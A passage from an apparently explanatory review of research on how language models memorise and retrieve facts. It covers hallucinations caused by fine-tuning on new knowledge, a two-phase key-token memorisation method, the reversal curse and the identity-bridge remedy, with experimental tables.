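| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversal query | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-hop query (the animal of Andoria's capital) | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The implying texts may work better partly because they give the model practice at using the fact as a step in a longer inference. To predict "green", the model has to retrieve the capital and then look up its colour in the passage. The advantage was also smaller for real facts. On MQuAKE-T, a dataset of facts recently added to Wikipedia, accuracy on questions that chain several facts was 27.4% before training, 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on implying texts.

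Zhang and colleagues argue that plain statements teach so little because the model can predict them from co-occurrence alone, which it learns faster than the underlying association. Once co-occurrence has brought the loss as low as it can go, training has almost no error left to correct, so further repetition can do little to strengthen the association.

They also found that the two kinds of learning lay mostly in different layers. When they undid the changes that plain statements had made to the middle layers, the model lost its ability to answer direct questions. Its multiple-choice score depended instead on the lowest third of the layers. They therefore trained the model on plain statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their pretrained values, and trained it again on the same text. This raised two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest third from the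 start gave 40.5%, probably because the model then learned the co-occurrences in those layers. A model can evidently learn more from plain text than it does in ordinary training, though rewriting the text worked far better.

### What new facts do to old answers

Memorising new facts can also make a model give false answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions.

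The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and these did almost no harm. After 50 epochs it had memorised everything, and they did considerable harm. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

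Here K is the share of the fine-tuning dataset made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 41%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower the score to about 36%.

The most damage here occurred when the model had learned every new fact, which is the goal of rote memorisation. But the repetition itself did almost no harm. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on facts it already answered reliably, its accuracy on other such facts was 98.7% at early stopping and 98.4% after 50 epochs. When they fine-tuned it only on unknown facts, the same measure fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

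Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models and traced it to similarity between names. They invented places and taught a model which real country each one was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the new names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a shortage of storage space cannot easily explain the difference.

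The lookup table of associative memory offers an explanation. It keeps facts apart only if the embeddings of different subjects are at right angles, and those of real names overlap. If Φ now stands for the model's internal representation of a name, teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also changes its answer for Milan:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = s × (Φ(Bergadena) · Φ(Milan))

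where s depends on the learning rate and the answers involved. The identifiers overlap less with real cities, so they have less effect. Kaplan and colleagues also tested names at two levels in between, using 10,000 new facts each time. As the average similarity to real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the loss of accuracy rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

Self-distillation can prevent most of this harm. The model trains on the new facts with a penalty for drifting from the output probabilities of a frozen earlier copy. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, which taught 8,000 new facts, the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. Training only the attention weights also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

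In other follow-up work, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which would produce false answers of the same kind. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of restricting fine-tuning to what a model has already stored. Such restrictions may suit a developer who wants to teach a model a task or a style, but they don't help one who wants to add facts.

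### Memorised exceptions

Memorisation can also keep a model from learning a rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In 90% of the training pictures, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, so the background is an easy but spurious cue. The other 10% break this pattern. If the model cannot memorise individual pictures, it eventually has to learn to recognise the animals themselves to classify these exceptions. If it can, it may keep relying on the background and memorise the exceptions by their incidental details.

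Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier. When the background is easy enough to learn and each example has enough random detail, the classifier gets every training example right but follows the background on new ones. If new backgrounds match the animal only half the time, its accuracy is no better than chance. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 72.6% on the worst group. A method that discourages memorisation raised worst-group accuracy to 88.1% but lowered the average to 90.4%.

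This evidence comes from classifiers, and an atomic fact has no underlying rule that memorisation could displace. The closest parallel is in how a model retrieves facts. When trained on the fixed biographies, a model could predict the employer perfectly from the earlier sentences, but the question did not include those sentences. As in the co-occurrence experiments, once the model predicted the text well, training stopped correcting it, whatever cue it was using.

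Memorised exceptions can also be harmless. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and on two-hop queries, with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. The models memorised nearly all the wrong answers and still reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems. They first learned to give the correct answers even to the mislabelled problems, and only later memorised the wrong ones.

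The trained models also continued to perform the correct computation internally. In the addition model, Du and colleagues could read the first digit of the correct sum from a middle layer in about half of the mislabelled problems, before the last layer replaced it with the memorised digit. In the two-hop model, removing information about the bridge entity made the memorised wrong answers less likely, although a model could in principle store those answers without it. The models apparently used their reasoning to produce the memorised exceptions.

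The two studies differ in what a model can learn from the exceptions. In Bayat's study, the exceptions are the only evidence against the background cue, so a model that memorises them without learning from them loses that evidence. In Du's study, the exceptions are random errors, and the other 95% of the examples still support the right rule. However, Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the share of wrong answers grows.

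### Facts that nothing else implies

Some facts leave a model no alternative to memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a model has memorised a training example as

P(right answer | trained with the example) − P(right answer | trained without it)

Suppose a model that has seen the name of Gene Finley's mother always gives it correctly, and a model that has not must guess among 100 women. Their accuracy differs by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Better pattern-finding would not reduce this gap, because no other fact in the data implies the answer.

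Feldman's argument concerns examples that occur only once. Training data might, for instance, name the mothers of ten famous people many times and the mothers of 400 obscure people once each. Later, 60% of the questions are about the famous people's mothers and 40% are about the mothers of 200 of the obscure people. A model that memorises only the famous people's mothers, and guesses among 100 women for the rest, will be right 60.4% of the time, while one that also memorises all 400 obscure facts will be right every time. Half of those 400 facts are never tested, but nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the other half, so the model has to store them all.

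Feldman proves a general result of this kind for data in which many rare cases together make up a large share. One calculation assumes 50,000 possible cases and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common case having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples then occur only once. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's 15%.

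The theory was developed for classifiers, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. The theory is a strong argument against the idea that a good model should memorise as little as possible, but it gives no reason to repeat a fact in a single wording. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorising rare examples separately may also help a model do better on new combinations of them.

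## Teaching a meaning for facts already memorised by rote

Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models memorised every text but failed on held-out questions, even after fine-tuning on the same questions about other people. Wu and colleagues got much better results in a similar two-phase test on pretrained models. In phase 1, a model memorised pairs of names joined by a meaningless key token. In phase 2, they fine-tuned it on a few of those pairs written in ordinary English, then tested whether it could retrieve the rest in English.

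### The two phases

The facts covered five relations: a book's author, a country's capital, a person's school, a person's mother, and a thing's category (for example, Blazepeak is an astronomical observatory). Each relation had 100 invented facts and its own key token, which the researchers added to the model's vocabulary with a random embedding. In phase 1, the model trained for up to 20 epochs on lines such as "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", predicting each line token by token as in pretraining.

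In phase 2, the researchers trained the model on some of the pairs again, this time in real wordings. For example, the prompt might be "The author of Symphony of the Forsaken is" and the desired response "Joseph Boyden". This phase usually lasted one epoch. The researchers varied how many pairs it included and how many wordings it used for each relation.

The researchers wrote one wording per relation and had GPT-4 produce variants, keeping ten wordings for training and ten for testing. The test wordings range from plain ("Who wrote Symphony of the Forsaken?") to very contrived (one is about who "breathed life into" the work). The wordings for the mother relation are loose, because most are about parents in general and one training prompt is about who "sired" the person.

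### From 0.36 to 0.76

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After phase 1, its generation accuracy on the test wordings was 0.36, averaged over the five relations. One epoch of phase 2, with 50 pairs per relation and a single wording, raised this to 0.76. The table shows how accuracy changed with the amount of material in phase 2.

| Pairs per relation | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 4 wordings | 10 wordings |
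|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding a second wording helped far more than adding another 50 pairs. This fits the earlier evidence that varied wording helps, though here only some of the facts needed it. With ten wordings for only ten pairs per relation, accuracy reached 0.89. The bottom row shows results only for new wordings, because a model trained on all 100 pairs in phase 2 had no held-out facts left.

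Wu and colleagues repeated the test on eight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 families, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs and one wording. All eight improved after phase 2 in generation accuracy, multiple-choice accuracy and answer probability. The result is well replicated in fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024, but untested on frontier models.

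### Repetition beyond perfect recall

More epochs of phase 1 made phase 2 more effective, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rote memorisation were harmful in itself. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which memorised 100 book–author pairs for different numbers of epochs, then trained for one epoch on 50 of them in one real wording.

| Epochs of memorising | Accuracy with the key token | Accuracy on new wordings | Answer probability on new wordings |
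|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The jump between 3 and 6 epochs is weak evidence about overtraining, because the model had learned only about half of the pairs after 3 epochs. The later rows are better evidence. By epoch 6 the model already recalled every author when given the key token, yet four more epochs of training on the same lines raised its accuracy on new wordings from 0.89 to 0.98. Its answer probability was still rising at epoch 20.

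The benefit of longer memorising levels off. With 100 pairs and ten wordings in phase 2, accuracy averaged over all five relations was 0.948 after 10 epochs of memorising and 0.950 after 20.

Phase 2 also worked with a single pair. After 10 epochs of memorising, the model trained for eight epochs on one book and its author, in one wording. It then answered correctly about the other books every time in that wording and 75% of the time in new wordings. Accuracy on new wordings was almost the same (76%) after 20 epochs of memorising. In Llama 2 7B, however, accuracy depended heavily on how well the model had memorised the pairs. With a single pair in phase 2, accuracy on new wordings was 44% after 5 epochs of memorising and 81% after 20. With 50 pairs, the gap was smaller (77% and 87%).

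A pretrained model has already learned what an author is, which one example can't teach. It has also learned that "The author of Symphony of the Forsaken is" should lead to a person's name, and the authors in this dataset were mostly real writers. The example only has to link the familiar wording to the memorised pairs. The biography models were trained from scratch, so they had much less prior learning to build on.

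### Prompts that should not work

Even the score of 0.36 before phase 2 needs explaining, because the model had not yet seen the facts in ordinary words. Wu and colleagues reran the experiment with five random seeds and several kinds of prompt, including the subject's name alone and the name followed by small talk about the weather, weekend plans or favourite colours. The table gives the average scores after phase 1 and phase 2. Before any training, every average was between 0 and 0.05.

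| Prompt | Generation accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key token | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Trained wording | 0.52 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.17 → 0.77 |
| New wordings | 0.38 → 0.75 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.01 → 0.18 |
| Subject alone | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Subject and small talk | 0.03 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

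Given only the subject, the model almost always wrote the right object, although the object had almost no chance of coming immediately after the subject. This is probably because the model learned whole lines in phase 1, so it continued "Gene Finley" with the key token and then "Cody Ross". That counts as correct because the name may appear anywhere in the answer. If the model sometimes repeated the subject's name in its answers, the same effect may explain part of the 0.38 it scored on new wordings after phase 1.

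The small-talk results are a more serious problem. After phase 2, the model named the right object in 26% of these tests, up from 3%. Generation accuracy rose by 23 percentage points on these prompts, which were not about the fact, compared with 37 points on new wordings. Some of the headline gain could come from the model becoming more likely to name the object after any text about the subject. Wu and colleagues suggest that side effects of the training or spurious memorisation may explain the small-talk score.

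They also write that performance on the subject alone and on unrelated prompts did not change, which is true of answer probability but not of generation accuracy. Answer probability is the better evidence for their view. It rose from 0.01 to 0.18 on new wordings and stayed near zero after small talk. But 0.18 is modest, and it shows how much lenient marking raised the score of 0.75.

Small talk is also an easy control. The paper's own standard for generalisation requires a harder one, such as teaching a model only who Gene Finley's mother is, then checking that it doesn't answer "Cody Ross" when asked where Finley went to school.

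The multiple-choice scores have a separate weakness, which is that the wrong options come from a general pool of real people and things. The options for one book's author include "neutron star" and "lutheran" alongside writers. If few of the wrong options appeared in the fine-tuning data, a model could beat the chance level of 0.01 by favouring names it had recently been trained on. This might be why the model scored 0.17 after small talk even before phase 2.

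### How the key token might acquire a meaning

Wu and colleagues propose that phase 2 gives the key token the meaning of the real wording. If "Gene Finley X" and "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" put the network into similar internal states, the network can also use a pair memorised with the key token to answer the question.

To test this, they compared the last-layer representations of different prompts at the final token, which the model uses to predict what comes next. Cosine similarity is 1 if two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the key token and the new wordings rose from 0.58 after phase 1 to 0.71 after phase 2, while the similarity between the key token and small talk stayed at 0.50.

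The trained wording fits this account less well. Its similarity to the key token was already 0.87 after phase 1 and rose only to 0.90, although the probability of the right answer rose from 0.17 to 0.77. The similarity may have started high partly because the basic training wordings, such as "The capital of Kalindor is", break off where the answer should come, as a key-token prompt does. Most of the test wordings, by contrast, are complete questions.

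The researchers also measured how clearly the model separates the five relations:

separation = average similarity within a relation − average similarity between relations

For key-token prompts, separation was 0.058 before training, 0.116 after two epochs of memorising, 0.191 after 20, and 0.258 after phase 2. They take this as a sign that rote learning already organises facts by relation. But all the key-token prompts for one relation end in the same symbol, so some separation is expected once the model has learned to distinguish the symbols. For prompts containing only the subject, separation rose only from 0.051 to 0.086 during memorisation, then fell to 0.074.

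A further experiment gives stronger support. After phase 2, the model memorised 100 new facts per relation with the same key tokens and no real wordings. It then gave the new answers a high probability in both the trained and the test wordings. The model had never seen these facts with a question, so the link between question and key token must have carried over from the earlier facts. An experimenter could in principle teach the wordings once and then add new facts using only the key tokens.

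### Other languages and translated names

Qwen2.5 is multilingual. After a phase 2 that used ten English wordings, the researchers also asked it the questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Generation accuracy was high in all four languages as long as the names stayed in English. Answer probability was highest for English, followed by Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese.

The key token's similarity to the German wordings rose from 0.61 to 0.88, but its similarity to the Chinese ones fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29. If the model can still answer in Chinese, recall does not require the key token to move closer to the wording of the question, at least in the last layer.

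When the researchers translated the names as well, the model could no longer recall the facts, apparently because it had attached each fact to a particular spelling. This limits how far the facts generalise, although the names were invented, so the model could not have learned established translations for them in pretraining.

### Leaving out the key token

Two other experiments tested whether the key token matters. In one, the model memorised pairs with nothing between them, as in "Gene Finley Cody Ross". Phase 2 then slightly raised the probability of the right answer in the trained wording, but not in new wordings. Storing which two names go together was therefore not enough for the model to generalise. It also seems to need something that marks all the pairs as instances of the same relation.

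In the other experiment, the model memorised the facts in one real wording, and phase 2 used a second wording. The model learned to retrieve held-out facts in the second wording but became much worse with the first, and its generation accuracy on the test wordings fell noticeably. When the model had memorised the facts with a key token instead, its accuracy with that token fell only from 1.00 to 0.99 after phase 2. Wu and colleagues conclude that a meaningless symbol works better for the memorisation phase than a phrase that already has a meaning.

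This limits how far the main result applies to rote memorisation in general. A model that memorises "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" from ordinary text is closer to the second experiment, which had worse results. The high scores come from facts stored in an unusually uniform format, designed so that later training could give it a meaning.

### Compared with ordinary fine-tuning

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model directly on all 500 facts in real wordings. The table gives the total training tokens and the accuracy on new wordings. The two-phase models in the table memorised the pairs for 10 epochs.

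| Training | Wordings | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 6 epochs | 1 | 66,000 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary, 10 epochs | 1 | 110,000 | 0.52 |
| Two-phase, 50 pairs per relation | 1 | 105,500 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, 1 epoch | 10 | 239,000 | 0.91 |
| Two-phase, 10 pairs per relation | 10 | 123,900 | 0.89 |
| Two-phase, 100 pairs per relation | 10 | 349,000 | 0.95 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on a single wording is also rote memorisation, and afterwards the model could answer only about half of the reworded questions. Training for 10 epochs instead of 6 did not help. The two-phase model did much better with about the same number of tokens. With ten wordings, the methods were close in accuracy, but the two-phase model could be trained on about half the tokens.

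Wu and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the key token, which they describe as about 20 times shorter than a typical real wording. But one pass through the 500 facts took 10,000 tokens with key tokens and 11,000 with a single real wording, so the shorter format saved little. With ten wordings, the saving came from using them on only ten pairs per relation instead of 100. Memorising all the facts in one plain wording and then rewording a few might save nearly as much, although the experiment with two real wordings suggests it would be less reliable.

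### Compared with facts in the prompt

In another comparison, the untrained model received the fact in the prompt, directly before the question. The two-phase model beat it on all three measures, and its results varied less between wordings and languages. With the fact in the prompt, the untrained model distinguished poorly between relevant questions and small talk.

This result is weaker evidence for the value of memorisation than it appears, because the two-phase model had been trained to give the object as its answer, in ten wordings and on 50 pairs per relation. The other model had no such training, and base models of this size are often poor at answering in the expected form. To separate the value of stored facts from that of this training, both models would need the same training on the question format. In the harder tests that follow, models did far better with facts in the prompt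 than with facts in the weights.

### Effects on what the model already knew

The researchers report that the two phases leave unrelated knowledge intact. They tested the trained model on real facts from the five relations it had trained on and from ten others, such as record labels and official languages. Generation accuracy on the ten other relations rose from 0.17 to 0.22 at a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that let the model learn 97% of the new facts.

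However, at the same learning rate, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.56 on the other relations and from 0.58 to 0.41 on the trained ones. A higher rate lowered these scores further, to 0.41 and 0.35, and the main experiments used an even higher rate. At a rate low enough to protect the old facts, the model learned only 7% of the new ones. This looks like the trade-off that Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues described.

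On MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score 0.25, the model's score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 after phase 1 and recovered to 0.40 after phase 2. Rote memorisation seems to have disrupted the model's general ability to answer questions, and a little training on real questions restored it.

Facts that contradict a model's existing knowledge are harder to teach it. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues changed the objects of 400 real facts in each of five relations, for instance making Paris the capital of Germany, and taught the model the false versions in two phases. Among the facts it had originally known, the model gave only the false answer for 29%, both answers for 37%, only the true answer for 12% and neither for 21%. Among those it had not known, it gave the false answer for 56%. The old and new facts can evidently coexist in the same weights.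 Wu and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning can teach the model a harmful false interpretation of memorised facts while it still answers the original questions correctly.

### Reversal queries

The researchers also tried the method on reversal queries, using only the mother relation and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In phase 1, the model memorised 100 pairs of names, with the mother's first and the child's second. In phase 2, it trained on 50 of these pairs in the opposite direction, with sentences stating that the second person was the child of the first. The researchers then tested it on the other 50 pairs using the same reversed wording.

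Multiple-choice accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 0 to 0.26, or about 13 of the 50, and was higher when phase 1 had lasted longer. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.01, which is chance level, so the two-phase model had clearly learned something about reversing memorised pairs.

The model first needed reversed examples of half the pairs, so the result does not show that rote memorisation alone makes facts reversible. Even with those examples, it failed on about three-quarters of the other pairs. When the prompt included the original fact, accuracy was 1.00, which suggests that the failures came from storage or retrieval.

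### Two-hop queries

The two-hop queries required the model to link a mother to her child and then to the child's school. For example, if Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother and Gene Finley went to Redwood University, the model should complete "The child of Cody Ross is educated at" with "Redwood University". The training text never mentioned a mother together with her child's school. The training prompts were ordinary sentences, unlike those in the main experiment.

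The model first memorised the 100 mother facts for 0 to 20 epochs. It then trained for 15 epochs on the mother facts and 100 school facts together, each in its own sequence.

| Epochs on mother facts alone | Generation accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Wu and colleagues read this as evidence that deeper memorisation gives a model a stable base for reasoning. They also call their reasoning experiments preliminary, and the figures justify that caution. They label the first row as having no rote memorisation, but that model still trained on every mother fact 15 times in the second stage, so the rows compare 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 passes through the mother facts. Generation accuracy was flat from 15 to 30 passes and more than doubled at 35.

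A sudden jump of this kind is possible, but the evidence here is a single training run of one small model on one pair of relations. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change between the last two rows. If the model had become better at finding the right school, that school should have ranked above the wrong options more often. The final score of 0.16 is also no higher than the 0.17 that Qwen2.5-1.5B got after small talk in the main experiment, where it could not have been reasoning about the question.

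The score of 0.14 is also hard to interpret. A model that had learned only which schools were common in the data would get some queries right, and the shuffled-answer test of Balesni and colleagues could check for this. Because the score measures generation accuracy, the model could also write the child's name before the school, which would be written reasoning.

The model scored 0.95 when both facts were in the prompt, so it could combine them when it didn't have to retrieve them from its weights. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, new biomedical facts. It recalled 99.8% of them but correctly answered only 7.8% of the questions that required chaining two.

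## Why a fact learned in one direction fails in reverse

Wu and colleagues got a small model to reverse about a quarter of the held-out facts, but only after training it on the reversed form of other facts from the same list. Models without that training usually score zero.

### The experiment that gave the problem its name

In the main experiment of *The Reversal Curse*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on facts about invented celebrities. One set put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, and each fact was worded 30 ways in the same order. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that each description fits only one person, so a reversed question has a single right answer.

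| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

Since a model can partly learn a fact and still score zero on accuracy, the researchers also compared the probability it assigned to the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They did this for three training runs at each of four model sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference.

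Varied wording helped the biography models a lot, but it did not help models reverse facts, presumably because every wording kept the original order. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders and enlarging the dataset more than tenfold did not help either. But models could reverse a sentence when it was given in the prompt.

The paper suggests that training on "A is B" changes what the model stores about A, so that A leads to B. The size and direction of the change depend only on how well the model predicted B from A, so the change need not affect what B leads to. Entries in the lookup table of associative memory also have a direction, so storing the pair (A, B) gives score(A, B) = 1 and leaves score(B, A) at 0.

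The researchers also found that GPT-4 named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since they did not know how often GPT-4's training text stated each fact in each order.

### Word order and the meaning of relations

A model trained on the sentence "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" could fail to answer "Who is Cody Ross's child?" for either of two reasons. The question uses a different relation, so the model has to know that "mother" and "child" are inverses. It also starts from the person who came last in the training sentence. Most tests of reversal combine these two differences.

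In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them separately. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on sentences such as "A is the father of B", then asked the models four kinds of question.

| Question | Answer | Needs the inverse relation | Runs against the trained order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is the father of who?" | B | No | No |
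| "Who is the son of A?" | B | Yes | No |
| "Who is the father of B?" | A | No | Yes |
| "B is the son of who?" | A | Yes | Yes |

The training text described groups of three invented people. A complete group had seven facts: a relation such as father and son stated both ways, a symmetric relation such as friendship stated both ways, and three jobs. The number of complete groups ranged from 2,000 to 200,000. The text also included 500 test groups, each with one direction of each relation left out. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about the complete groups only.

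Under the best conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions such as "Who is the son of A?", which need the inverse relation but follow the trained order. They did far worse on questions that reversed the trained order, whether or not these needed the inverse relation. Symmetric relations such as "friend" give the cleanest comparison, because the inverse is the same word and the model has no second word to learn. The gap between the two orders was about as large for friends as for fathers and sons. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal fails mainly because of word order.

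The evidence that the models learned how inverse relations work is weaker. Each A in the test groups was related to only one other person, so a model could answer correctly without using the word "son", by naming the person paired with A. Another test used people who had never appeared in training. The prompt stated that A was the father of B, and the model had to complete "B is the son of". Models trained on 2,000 complete groups scored near zero on this test but above 95% on people from the training data, which suggests that they had been naming the person usually paired with A.

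With more training data, the models did learn to complete the sentences about new people. Accuracy rose sharply once there were more than 2,000 complete groups and reached 95% for inverse relations at 10,000, provided that each group appeared in ten different paragraphs. With one paragraph per group, accuracy was only 13.5%. When the test used questions instead of unfinished sentences, accuracy rose sharply only after 20,000 groups. GPT-2 itself, already pretrained on ordinary text, scored 6% before any of this training, 38% after 30,000 groups and 99% after 50,000. These results may still overstate what the models understood because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a model might succeed by matching names in such a short prompt.

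The finding about order still holds. The models did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", even though it uses the same relation word as the training sentence and so requires no knowledge of inverses.

However, with 2,000 complete groups, accuracy on such questions peaked at around 50%, compared with zero in the GPT-3 experiment. The researchers had shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, so A's name sometimes came after a sentence about B. This may have given the models some practice at predicting A from B.

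Zhu and colleagues also report that the gap disappears for jobs, which appear in both orders in the training text. But they name the person and ask for the job in both versions of the question, so the result does not test reversal.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a diffusion language model of the same size, which learns to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. An ordinary model predicts the next word using only the text before it. With the diffusion model, the gap almost vanished, and accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher on the questions that ran against the trained order. Zhu and colleagues treat this result as qualitative. They had not fully worked out how to train the diffusion model, and they had also added single sentences and incomplete paragraphs to its training text so that it could not fill in hidden words by copying from the next sentence. They did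 not test whether order has the same effect in pretrained models.

### Two couples worked by hand

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple transformer cannot reverse facts learned in one direction, but that adding apparently empty statements of the form "A is A" allows it to do so.

Suppose a one-layer transformer learns that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dave. Each question consists of a person and a relation. The model scores each possible answer by adding the person's contribution to the relation's (ignoring a constant factor), and one matrix W holds all these contributions. The four people's embeddings are at right angles to one another. The embedding of "wife" is the negative of that of "husband", an idealised version of what pretraining might teach. The inverse relation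 is therefore built into the model, so any failure to reverse a fact must have another cause.

Training has to make the right answer score higher than every other answer, and many matrices would do this. Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem which implies that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards a particular one. Apart from its overall scale, this is the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score each right answer at least 1 higher than the others. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors along its main directions. It tends to be small when different parts of the matrix can share the same directions.

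With two couples, four numbers determine how well the model tells one couple from the other:

- l is how much more the input "Alice" supports Bob than Dave
- f is how much more "Alice" supports Alice than Carol
- m is how much more "Bob" supports Bob than Dave
- g is how much more "Bob" supports Alice than Carol

By symmetry, the same numbers apply when Carol or Dave is the input. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on g, because the word "wife" adds the same amount to Alice's score as to Carol's.

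The part of the nuclear norm that involves these numbers is

cost = √(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

Training on the two husband facts requires l to be at least 1, so that "Alice" leads to Bob and not to Dave. It doesn't constrain f, m or g. With l = 1 and f = m = 0, the formula becomes √(1 + g² + 2|g|), which is 1 + |g|. Any nonzero g increases this value without helping with any training example. Training therefore leaves g at 0, so Alice ties with Carol.

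Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" and the same statement for the other three people requires f and m to be at least 1 as well. With f = l = m = 1, the penalty is √5 (about 2.24) if g is 0, but only 2 if g is 1, because one direction is enough instead of two when all four numbers are equal. Raising g from 0 to 1 now lowers the penalty, even though no example has Bob as the input and Alice as the answer.

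The rest of the nuclear norm comes from telling husbands and wives apart as groups. This part limits how far g can rise, because the answer to "The name of Bob is" must still be Bob, not Alice. Minimising the whole norm gives g ≈ 0.44. The next table shows the scores of all four people.

| Training | Question | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband facts only | Alice's husband | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
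| Husband facts only | Bob's wife | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| With "A is A" | Alice's husband | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With "A is A" | Bob's wife | 0.86 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −1.14 |

After training on the husband facts alone, the model ranks both wives above both husbands, so it has learned what sort of answer the question needs, but it can't match each wife to her husband. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that a model can learn what a relation means and still fail when a question reverses the order used in training.

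Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on ten couples, and its weights matched the derivation. The model got all ten reversed questions right with the extra statements, but without them the right answers ranked no higher than before training.

### The identity bridge in a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues call the "A is A" statements an identity bridge. They tested whether it works in a real language model by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on 100 couples, made by pairing ordinary first names at random. When they trained it on forward facts only, its accuracy on the reversed questions stayed near zero.

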